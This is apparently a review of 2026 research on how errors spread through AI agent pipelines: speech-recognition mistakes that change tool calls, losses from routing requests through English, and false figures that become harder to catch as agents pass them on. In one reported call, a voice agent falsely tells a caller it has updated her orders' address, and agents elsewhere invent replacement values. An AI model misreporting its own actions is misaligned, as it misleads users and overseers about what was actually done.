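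Measures of semantic similarity can miss harmful recognition errors because the faulty sentence is still about the same thing. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "depart at fifteen" and "depart at fifty", which are almost identical in wording but give different departure times. They propose grading errors by their consequences instead. The lowest grade is for errors that affect only the wording, the middle grade is for errors that change what a listener understands but not the outcome, and the highest is for errors that change the outcome.

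### One wrong word in a request to an agent

An agent's outcome is easier to score because its tool call is either right or wrong. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) introduced SpeechEvalX, a test that changes one word of a request at a time. For "Set the temperature to 22", one version might replace "the" with "a" and another might replace "22" with "32". Both versions have the same word error rate (WER), but only the second should change the tool call.

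The experiment used 210 English requests that each contained an editable word of every type, so each row of the table covers the same requests. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edits didn't change what counted as the right action. A call is harmed if it was right with the correct text and wrong after the edit, and rescued if the reverse happened. The net loss is the number of harmed calls minus the number of rescued calls, divided by 210.

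| Role of the altered word | Calls harmed | Calls rescued | Net loss in percentage points (95% interval) | Net loss with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) | 23.3 |
| Number, date or identifier | 51 | 5 | 21.9 (16.7 to 27.6) | 19.0 |
| Named person, place or other entity | 40 | 4 | 17.1 (12.4 to 22.4) | 15.7 |
| Word that shows which action the user wants | 30 | 4 | 12.4 (8.1 to 17.1) | 10.5 |
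| Other value that the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 (5.7 to 13.8) | 8.6 |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.7) | 3.3 |
| Other word with no role in the action | 5 | 2 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.8) | 1.0 |

Changing a negation reduced the number of correct tool calls about nine times as much as changing a function word did. In Ruiz and Federico's translations, wrong function words were the most harmful substitutions, because every word of a translation counts towards TER. A tool call depends on only a few words of the request. SpeechEvalX also classifies words such as "not" as negations, which leaves mostly harmless words in its function-word category.

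Even a changed negation harmed only 58 of the 210 calls. Some of the others must have been wrong already, but in many cases the agent presumably worked out the right action from the rest of the request. The rescued calls are probably luck, since an altered request gives the model no better information. They show that a small change in wording can make a wrong call right or a right call wrong, so it makes sense to subtract them from the harmed calls.

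In 103 of the 216 harmed calls, the agent chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value, as the clinic's agent did with the date. Another 48 had missing or invalid arguments, and 42 named the wrong tool. In 17, the agent made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool, and in six its output was malformed.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predict which edits will cause a failure. A predictor that used the share of words changed and basic facts such as the type of edit had an AUROC of 0.62. Adding two measures of the change in meaning raised it to 0.70, adding whether the edit touched any word that mattered for the action raised it to 0.73, and adding the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. Even the full predictor often ranked a harmless edit above a harmful one.

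### Errors from real recognisers

The edits show how much harm an error does when it occurs, but the total harm also depends on how often recognisers make each kind of error. Wang and colleagues ran audio of 594 requests from the VoiceAgentBench and BFCL Audio benchmarks through three recognisers. Given the correct text, the agent took the right action for 82.3% of the requests.

| Input to the agent | WER | Right action |
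|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

As in the translation experiment, the recogniser with the lowest WER gave the best results. WER still seems useful for choosing between recognisers, at least when they make a similar mix of errors.

Across the three recognisers, 42 transcripts contained an error in a negation, and the agent took a wrong action in 20 of them (48%). The rate was 34% for errors in numbers (35 of 104), 29% for entities (37 of 128) and 9% for function words (19 of 201). Negation errors were again the most harmful individually, but errors in numbers and entities each accounted for more failures because they were more common. These counts are weaker evidence of cause than the matched edits, because when one transcript contains errors in several roles, the same failure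 is counted under each.

SpeechEvalX uses only synthetic English speech, and each request needs at most one tool call, so the agent has no chance to ask a question. The edits match in word count but not in how likely a recogniser is to make them. Predicting harm from a word's role requires the correct transcript and the right action, so developers can use the method to analyse past errors but not to catch new ones during a call.

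Both agents were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might infer more from context. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* gives some reason to doubt that size alone solves the problem. The models it tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and differed in accuracy, but recognition errors lowered their accuracy by similar amounts. A single wrong character sometimes changed the question. But even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

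### Names and numbers in full conversations

A conversational agent can ask the user to repeat a detail, but mishearing one can block everything that follows. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested cascaded voice agents in three service domains and found a correlation of 0.93 across systems between how accurately they transcribed key entities and how many tasks they completed. Systems that transcribed fewer than 70% of the entities correctly completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Systems with better recognisers may also have better language models, so the recogniser may not explain the whole gap.

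*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents perform when they do the same tasks by voice instead of text. Its benchmark has 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model plays the caller with a synthetic voice, and a task counts as completed only if the final database records are right and the agent has given the caller the required information. The voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI take in audio directly, so the results don't measure cascades. But these agents still have to turn spoken names and numbers into exact text for their tool calls.

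With text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and there was no background noise or interruptions. With varied accents, noise, a poorer connection and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. The gap between text and voice depended heavily on the kind of task. Under the easier conditions, OpenAI's voice agent completed 71% of the shop's tasks, compared with 81% for GPT-5 with text. For the telephone company's tasks, the voice agent completed 28% and GPT-5 completed 90%.

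Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time in the shop's tasks. The three agents' average success rate fell by 10 percentage points with varied accents, 7 with interruptions and other natural turn-taking, and 4 with noise. Accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1, so the same caller can fare much worse with one provider than with another. The accents were synthetic, and real speakers might produce different results.

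Voice agents have since improved. Sierra, where most of the benchmark's creators work, reports in its *𝜏-voice* update that the best score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. The newer model, from xAI, reasons explicitly. The best text models scored about 85%. Sierra had not yet published a comparison with cascades.

Mishearing explains only part of the gap between voice and text. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that agents could usually complete with text or under easier sound conditions. The first serious error was a transcription error by the agent in 26 calls, a logical error by the agent in 29, and something the agent made up in 12.

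Several of these problems occurred in one call. The caller wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. The agent searched for her account with an email address she had never given, then interrupted her while she was spelling her surname. It found the account from her name and postcode, but made only one of the four required changes, to the address in her profile. It wrongly told her it had also changed the address on her orders.

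### Why spelling doesn't always help

The most common obstacle in the calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed was authentication, the step in which the agent checks who is calling. They instructed every agent to ask callers to spell names, emails and identifiers letter by letter. Agents still got them wrong, and then couldn't open the account or do anything else the caller wanted. A person who hears a familiar surname can often guess a missing letter, but an email address or an order number gives few such clues. The database requires an exact match, so one wrong character makes the lookup fail.

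Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, isolated this problem in 200 short calls, most of which required the agent to record a single missing detail. An agent that received the same tasks as text completed all of them. Four voice configurations, based on newer models from the same three providers, recorded the exact value under all three sound conditions in only 14% to 41% of tasks. Success varied greatly with the kind of detail:

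| Detail to record | Exact under all three sound conditions |
|---|---|
| Date | 60% |
| Phone number | 47% |
| Time | 43% |
| Person's name | 30% |
| Identification code | 25% |
| Postal address | 10% |
| Email address | 8% |
| Name of a medication | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which rules out many wrong readings. The fixed list of medication names could do the same for those names, but the agents didn't have it. An agent may therefore be more likely to get a name wrong than a number, although a wrong number is more likely to spoil a tool call.

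The simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected mistakes when an agent read a value back. Even so, when the first value recorded was wrong, agents that asked for the spelling and read the value back ended up with the right value in 35% of cases. The figure was 24% for agents that only asked for the spelling and 10% for agents that did neither. The agents chose when to check, so these differences may partly reflect which values they found difficult. Ray and Barres observed that agents often repeated the original error or invented a replacement.

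Tasks that require several details are harder still. In a smaller test with three details per call, agents recorded 75% of the individual values correctly but got all three right in only 53% of calls, so almost half of these callers would have had at least one wrong entry in their records. The 53% is higher than the 42% predicted by the product rule, which suggests that the errors tended to occur in the same calls.

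## What is lost when an agent works in a language other than its user's?

Translating requests into English can help an agent whose model is weak in the user's language, but it tends to reduce accuracy if the model already handles that language well. Translators make errors, and they can lose information even from a perfect transcript, because languages differ in what a speaker has to state explicitly.

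### Why developers translate into English

Most language models are trained on more text in English than in any other language, and developers usually write an agent's instructions and tool definitions in English. Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) note in *Translating the Translator* that developers often also require agents to pass results to one another in English.

Some test results seem to support this choice. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) found that models were far worse at calling tools when requests came in Arabic instead of English. Putting the tool descriptions into Arabic reduced performance slightly less. In the telephone tests by Mishra and colleagues, every model but one scored highest in English. One model scored more than 20 points lower in Tamil than in English, and another scored 30 points lower in Marathi.

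Such comparisons show what a developer could gain from a perfect translator. Real translators make mistakes that reduce this gain, and they do worst on questions that depend on local knowledge. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of such questions in 14 languages, reports an accuracy of 44.5% with the original wording and 36.4% with English translations.

### What a translation can change

An agent can misread a number even if the translator copies it exactly. In much of the Spanish-speaking world, "1.500" means fifteen hundred, but an agent working in English may read it as one and a half.

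Negative questions are risky because languages differ in how people answer them. If the clinic's agent asks "You don't want to keep the appointment?", a Korean patient who wants to cancel will normally say "yes", meaning "that's right, I don't". A word-for-word translation could lead the agent to keep the appointment.

Formality rarely affects the action an agent takes, but it affects the reply. Spanish has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and English has only one. Translation into English loses the difference, so the translator of the reply has to guess which word to use. Agents that work directly in the user's language also make such mistakes. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) extended the τ-Voice test to five more languages. Native speakers who reviewed the calls found agents mixing formal and informal address in Portuguese and leaving out honorifics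 in Korean.

Ambiguity can do more harm, because a translator often has to resolve it without telling anyone. For example, a Mandarin noun doesn't have to show whether it is singular or plural, so a translator working into English must choose between "my contact" and "my contacts", and the agent receives only the chosen version.

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) gives two examples of translated requests losing details the agent needed. In the first, a simulated user has two contacts in the United States and asks the agent to "delete my contact from the US". In all three English runs, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the request was for only one contact and asked which one the user meant. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian translations didn't show that the user had one contact in mind, and the agent deleted both. In the second, the user asked which cities they had "booked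 a cab to". Several translations lost the word "to", and the agent included a city where a ride had started.

### The cost of routing questions through English

Agrawal and colleagues measured this loss with XQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions that professionals translated from English. They used 300 questions each in Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and used the same model, Aya-23-8B, for every role.

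They ran each question three ways. In the first, one agent read the passage and answered in the user's language. In the second, one agent extracted the relevant facts and another answered from those facts alone, still in the user's language. In the third, the model translated the same extracted facts into English, answered in English and translated the answer back. The table shows how often the answer matched the wording of the reference answer.

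| Language | One agent | Two agents, user's language | English route | Loss from the English route | Right only in the user's language | Right only by the English route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 points | 66 questions | 27 questions |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 points | 67 questions | 17 questions |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 points | 102 questions | 19 questions |
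| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 points | 106 questions | 14 questions |

The last two columns count the questions that only one of the two chains got right. Chance is very unlikely to explain such lopsided counts, even in Spanish. But some questions were answered correctly only through the English route, so translation sometimes helped. A handoff in the user's own language also lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, presumably because the second agent no longer saw the passage.

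Agrawal and colleagues read 20 of the questions that only the chain working in the user's language got right. In one, the model translated the name of the American football player Kony Ealy as "Be Like Eli", and the answering agent then named a different player, Eli Manning. In another, "Sierra Freeway" came back as "Sierra Highway". Most people would accept that answer, but it failed the exact match.

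Exact matching favours the chain that stays in the user's language, because that chain can copy the passage's own words, which the reference answers use. Under F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, the Chinese loss falls from 27.7 points to 18.1, but the Hindi loss falls only from 30.6 to 27.9. Different wording explains part of the Chinese loss, and may explain more than F1 suggests, because F1 gives no credit for synonyms or alternative spellings of foreign names. The experiment had no human ratings, which would be needed to show how often the meaning was lost.

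The English route also used four model calls instead of two, because it needed an extra agent to translate the answer back into the user's language and a separate call to translate the facts. A fairer comparison would have added two rewriting steps to the other chain. The last translator also received only the short answer, without the question or passage that could have helped it choose the right words. On the other hand, the answering agent received the original English question, which a real system would have had to translate.

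Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the translation into English caused much of the damage. When the final answer was wrong, the translated facts shared much less text with the correct English answer. But that would also happen if the first agent had already failed to extract the answer before translation.

The experiment used one small model, which Agrawal and colleagues chose for its skill in many languages. They expect models that are weaker outside English to lose more. But such models also have more to gain from working in English, and a Telugu experiment suggests that the gain can be larger than the loss.

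### Recognition and translation in one Telugu chain

*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition, translation and answering together. It used 2,001 short quiz questions from YouTube videos in Telugu, a language of southern India. Annotators checked the transcripts and translated them into English, so the answering model could also receive the correct text in either language.

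Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main answering model, and Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a sample of answers, Gemini's grades had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of five Telugu speakers, though Gemini was slightly stricter.

| Text given to the answering model | Correct transcript | Seamless recogniser (WER 30%) | IndicWhisper recogniser (WER 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
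| English from the Indic translator | 3.05 | 2.80 | 2.61 |
| English from the Seamless translator | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.44 |

With the better recogniser and no translation, recognition errors made the answer worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. That is a modest effect for a recogniser with a word error rate of 30%. In one case, the recogniser garbled the word for ringworm, so a question about its cause became a question about hunting, and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Given the audio directly, Gemini scored 3.28, between its scores on the two recognisers' transcripts.

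The full chain scored between 2.44 and 2.80, while translations of the correct transcript scored 2.74 with one translator and 3.05 with the other. These ranges overlap only because the translators differ. With either translator, the average score was lower when the transcript came from either recogniser than when it was correct.

The losses from recognition and translation are roughly additive. With the better recogniser and the Seamless translator, recognition alone lost 0.23 points, translation alone lost 0.89, and the full chain lost 1.12, exactly their sum. With the weaker recogniser, the full chain lost less than the sum. Akkiraju and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, and they did accumulate, but nothing in these averages suggests that recognition errors made translation more harmful.

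Most of the loss from translation came from the machine translators rather than from English itself, since Gemini scored 3.52 with the human translations. But even the human translations sometimes lost context. When a question in Telugu asked about "our country's first satellite", it clearly meant India's, and Gemini answered "Aryabhata". When the question was in English, Gemini answered "Sputnik". Machine translation lowered scores most on questions about culture, from 3.76 to 2.42 with the Seamless translator.

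Choosing the translator by BLEU score would have led to worse answers from Gemini. On the better recogniser's transcripts, the Seamless translator scored 32.2 and the Indic translator 29.1, but Gemini gave better answers with the Indic translator.

Weaker models benefited from translation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.41 on correct Telugu text and 2.21 with the Indic translator. It still scored 1.96 when the translated text also contained recognition errors. Translation made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a stronger model. These results are evidence against the prediction that models weaker outside English lose more by working in English. The Telugu and Aya experiments aren't fully comparable, though, because the Telugu chain used dedicated translation systems, while Aya had to do its own translation.

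### Stronger agents in the user's own language

Several tests have measured how well recent agents work without any translation into English. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* uses a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, with the tasks and the phone's contents translated from English into ten languages. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages.

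A user who asks only once would notice a larger gap, since Opus did 14.0 points worse outside English on single attempts. Larger models didn't close the gap either. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, it was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest, because scores rose more with model size in English than in other languages.

The gap is a rough upper limit on how much performance could be recovered by translating into English first, since the English scores show what the agent could do after a perfect translation. The same agents weren't tested with a real translator, so these results can't show how much a developer would recover in practice.

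Part of the gap also comes from faults in the tests. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Opus's extra failures outside English to the agent, 35% to errors in the translated tasks and 10% to the automatic grader. A language model classified the failures, and human reviewers agreed with it in 128 of 140 cases. The translation was usually at fault when the agent failed every attempt at a task it could solve in English, while the agent was usually at fault when it failed only some attempts. A developer could use the same pattern to look for mistranslated requests.

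Much of the increase in Opus's failures involved too many or too few actions that change data, such as saving or deleting an item. Some of these mistakes were harmless. For example, an agent that created an event without one of the guests, then deleted it and created it again correctly, would fail because it took more actions than the answer key allowed.

*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) shows how much a faulty test can lower scores. Linguists corrected a machine-translated set of 165 agent tasks in five languages, and the scores of three leading models rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 33.3% to 62.4% in Korean, close to its 66.7% in English. In one task, machine translation had turned the expected answer "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub. The linguists also replaced some American settings with local ones, so not all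 of the gain came from correcting errors. After the corrections, the Arabic scores were still 19 to 30 points below the English ones.

### Which parts should be in the user's language?

An agent can read requests in one language and tool definitions in another. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with written customer service tasks in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. They changed the language of one part of the task at a time and averaged the results over three models.

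| What was in the other language | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 62% |
| Only the conversation | 61% |
| Only the tool descriptions | 55% |
| Conversation, tools, policies and database | 51% |

The models lost almost nothing when customers wrote in their own language and everything else stayed in English. A developer with a capable model may therefore not need a translator. The 55% covers only two of the three models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

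The 51% figure probably overstates how hard it is to work entirely in another language. The tests used translations that the team had not yet corrected, and in 19% of the order items the team checked, the product's name differed from its name in the translated catalogue. All three models scored lowest on shop tasks in this condition, and the mismatched names may be one reason.

Switching languages within a task can lower a model's performance. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. The average score was 0.83 when everything was in one language, 0.75 when only the content was in another, and 0.69 when only the answer had to be in another. So an agent that works on English text may lose accuracy when it has to reply in Spanish.

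### Keeping tool values in a fixed form

Agents sometimes choose the right tool but enter a value in the wrong language. If the clinic's booking system expects the status "confirmed", a call with "confirmada" will fail. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) calls this a parameter value language mismatch.

Translating every value into English would cause other errors. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses a consistency measure that requires text values to be in the user's language. The two positions are compatible if developers treat each field according to its purpose. A status code needs the exact form the system expects, but a patient's message to a Spanish-speaking doctor should stay in Spanish.

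*SEATauBench* separates the text that the model reads from the values that the software uses:

1. Before translation, a program replaces identifiers, status codes and tool names with placeholders, so that the translator can't alter them.
2. The translator first translates the allowed values for each tool. These become a glossary for translating everything else.
3. While the agent works, it sees the translated descriptions and choices. When it calls a tool, a program converts its chosen value back to the fixed English form.
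4. The program translates the tool's response before the agent reads it.

The glossary must work in both directions. If "gift card" and "credit card" had the same translation, the program couldn't tell which one the agent meant. Nguyen and colleagues found no such collisions in 430 checks of allowed values, although a reviewer found these two kinds of card confused elsewhere in the Indonesian text. Caciolai and colleagues also left identifiers unchanged and used a shared table of terms, but their Mandarin version still gave one type of property two names, so a search for that type couldn't find all the right entries.

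Names are harder to fix in advance because the caller supplies them. In *τ-Multilingual*, voice agents completed tasks at about the same rate in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but the rate was 14.7 percentage points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Agents from OpenAI and Google found the caller's account by an exact search in 81–85% of English calls, compared with 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls. Korean and Mandarin callers gave their family name first, as is normal in both languages, and agents often entered the family and given names in the wrong fields.

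Storing names in the caller's own script doesn't reliably help. Ray and colleagues tried it on 30 shop tasks in each of two languages. OpenAI's agent improved from 36.7% to 53.3% in Mandarin but fell from 63.3% to 36.7% in Hindi, while the results for Google's agent didn't change. With so few tasks, these differences are only weak evidence.

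## Why does an error become harder to spot as it is passed on?

Each stage turns what it receives into fluent text of the kind the next stage expects, and usually does not pass on the audio or document that would expose an error. A misspelled surname can still be noticed because a search for it usually fails, but many other errors give no such sign.

### How rewriting hides an error

Suppose the clinic's recogniser mistakes "cita" (appointment) for "cinta" (tape), so the transcript reads "cancele la cinta del doce". A Spanish speaker would wonder why a patient wants to cancel a tape, and could guess the intended word because the two sound alike. The translator outputs "Cancel the tape on the 12th". The request is still odd, but "tape" sounds nothing like "appointment", so an English reader loses the best clue to the correct word. If the translator wrote "Cancel the recording on the 12th"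 instead, the request would seem much less odd.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a case in medical notes where a recogniser turns "hypertension" into "hypotension", and a language model then writes a coherent history of a patient with the wrong condition. The paper argues that nobody could find such an error by skimming, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. Some errors are fluent even before a language model rewrites them, because recognisers sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the speech, as Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*.

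A later stage can also assign a high probability to a wrong result, because it calculates that probability as if its input were correct. Suppose the clinic's translator gives "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd" a probability of 0.99 given the transcript with "dos". The recogniser gave that transcript a probability of only 0.6, so the chance that the translation matches what the patient said is about 0.59 (0.99 × 0.6). An agent that receives only the 0.99 has no indication that the date needs checking.

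Automatic checks of translation quality can have the same weakness. *SpeechQE* (2024) points out that a checker which compares a translation with the recogniser's transcript is vulnerable to errors in that transcript. Such a checker would rate the clinic's translation highly. *HydraQE* (2026) presents a checker that works from the audio instead and outperformed those that rely on a transcript.

### Errors that software rejects and errors it accepts

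Ordinary software often stops when it receives a malformed value. If the clinic's agent called `cancel_appointment(day="doze")`, the booking system would probably raise an exception, which interrupts the program and reports the problem. It would accept `day=2`, even if that were the wrong day, because 2 is a valid day. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested arguments that were valid but wrong. These arguments made the agents fail two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and the agents rarely repeated the call with the right value.

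Software can fail silently too. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one with a success code and a wrong result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. The other five rejected unknown filters with an error message. Developers can therefore make a database reject what it doesn't recognise, whereas a translator or language model normally produces fluent output for almost any input.

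Agents respond very differently when a failure is visible. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took records of nine e-commerce workflows and selected 167 values that affected the outcome. They gave ten models three versions of each record: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with a visible failure at the same point. The models then continued the task and could call the original tool again to get the correct value.

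| Value in the record | Tasks solved (range across models) | Problem noticed and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% | – |
| Open failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Plausible but wrong | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Every model did better with no value than with a wrong one. They detected 34% of numbers shifted into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks wrong only in context. For example, "blockchain" is a plausible interest for a customer unless one knows that this customer watches local sports.

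### How a false figure becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how easy errors are to detect as they pass through a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can't compare the report with the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing most amounts by 15–40%.

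In one example, a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer explains that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the reasoning. Anyone with the filing can find the researcher's error by comparing two numbers, but finding it in the analyst's work requires redoing a calculation. Once the writer has added an explanation, deleting the false number would still leave the false conclusion in the text.

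Two checkers examined the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures, and the other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% | 76% |

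Detection fell most at the first handoff, when figures became calculations. But some planted figures may have disappeared from the text, leaving fewer to find. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report even without any checks.

A stronger checker helps, at least at the first stage. Four other models, working without the filings, found between 51% and 87% of the false figures in the researcher's output. They missed wrong dollar amounts more often than wrong percentages, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 13% higher than they are.

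### The four-state model

Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. The four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. To estimate the chances, they ran the chain of agents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and placed a program after each of the first three agents. The program compared the numbers with reference values and flagged the ones for the next agent to correct. The share of false figures that a check missed, called the escape probability, was 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer.

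The model predicts that, of 1,000 false figures like Boeing's, 246 would pass the first check, 119 would also pass the second, and 106 (10.6%) would pass all three.

The three checks together caught 76.9% of the false figures, so about 231 in 1,000 passed all of them, more than twice as many as this multiplication predicts. The second and third checks added only 1.5 percentage points because they mostly caught figures that the first had already caught.

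The 89.3% is also misleading, because it is a share of all 346 planted figures. Only 24.6% of them were still in the writer's text when the third check ran. That check caught 10.7% of all the planted figures, or roughly 43% of those that remained. By the same calculation, the first check caught about 78% and the second about 74%. Errors still became harder to catch once they were part of a narrative, but by much less than the escape probabilities suggest.

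With a check after each of the first three agents, 16.2% of the planted figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with one check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the late check could only flag errors, while the early ones could get them corrected. A late check that sent the report back to the analyst might have done much better. The early checks also had reference values, which a real system would need to get from the filings. In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one.

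### Another meaning of "escape"

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination escape" for a fix that reduces wrong tool calls in the set-up developers tuned it for but causes more of them in other set-ups. The term does not refer to errors slipping past a check. The team tested five fixes on two small models, with six versions of the tool definitions. For example, one version renamed the correct tool, and another added tools with similar names.

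With the original definitions, the fixes lowered the error rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points. With the other five versions, they raised it by an average of about 2.7 points (13.5 in total), so the average across all six was slightly worse than before. One reason is that models tend to call tools by the names they predict, and the fixes made them do so more often. A developer who tests only the original definitions would see an improvement and miss the new errors.

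### Do independent agents make 17 times as many errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several ways of organising a group, across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. Relative to a single agent's baseline of 1, "error amplification" was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised groups.

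Kim and colleagues define these two figures as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the run records. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53% of their tasks and no group can fail 17 times as often as that. The figures are easy to misread this way, since InfoQ (2026) reported that independent agents can amplify errors up to about 17 times, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) discusses the two figures alongside a ratio of failure probabilities.

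The paper also defines a ratio of failure rates, which it puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success was 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for centralised groups. These averages mean that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised groups 1.01 times as often. Adding a coordinator therefore avoided nearly all the extra failures, but centralised groups still did no better on average than a single agent. Results varied greatly by task, with centralised groups raising success from 35% to 63% in financial analysis but lowering it from 57% to 28% in a planning game.

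Independent agents don't build on one another's results, so this comparison is weak evidence about chains. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) is more relevant because it tested groups with some faulty agents. Performance fell by 23.7% when the agents worked in a line, by 10.5% when they worked as equals and by 5.5% when a higher-level agent compared several versions of the answer.

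### When later steps correct errors

Passing text along a chain can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had one model write an answer and one or two more revise it, on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They tracked claims from one version to the next in 500 runs. Later models corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims and made 7.3% worse. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale where 1 is worst.

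Some of this improvement may come from the order of the models rather than from correction. The averages for each model exactly match those for each position, so GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama-3-70B may simply make fewer unsupported claims. The chains also deleted or wrongly changed 15.2% of the claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. But a single model that revised its own answer also improved, from 0.418 to 0.371, so revision itself probably helped.

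These models had two advantages over Singh and Pawar's reviewer. They saw the original question and all earlier answers, and they could check a claim about photosynthesis against what they had learned in training. The reviewer could not use general knowledge to work out which day a patient wanted to cancel.

### What decides whether an error survives

Whether a later step can spot an error depends most on whether it has evidence that would look different if the result were wrong. Suppose the clinic asks a second model whether "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd" is a sensible request. The model would approve 95% of correct dates and 95% of wrong ones, so its approval leaves the probability that the date is right at 0.6.

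Now suppose that the agent looks in the booking system instead, and that a correct date matches an appointment 95% of the time but a wrong one only 20% of the time. After a match, the probability is

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88.

This check would catch a wrong date for most patients, or justify more confidence in a right one. But it would make the agent more confident in the wrong date for the patient with appointments on both days, and then only the audio or the patient could reveal the mistake.

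Agreement between agents doesn't show that a statement is true if they all rely on the same text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a single false statement in agents' shared context can spread until the whole group accepts it.

Evidence of an error also has to affect what happens next. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met certain conditions, and made the catalogue silently return wrong counts. They checked each count by adding the number of records that meet a condition to the number that don't, which should equal the total. If a catalogue of 400 records ignores the condition, it returns 400 both times, and the sum of 800 reveals the error. They then had a language model judge each result, with or without this evidence, and either passed its verdict to the agent as advice or used it to block the result. The table shows the share of wrong answers,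 averaged over seven models.

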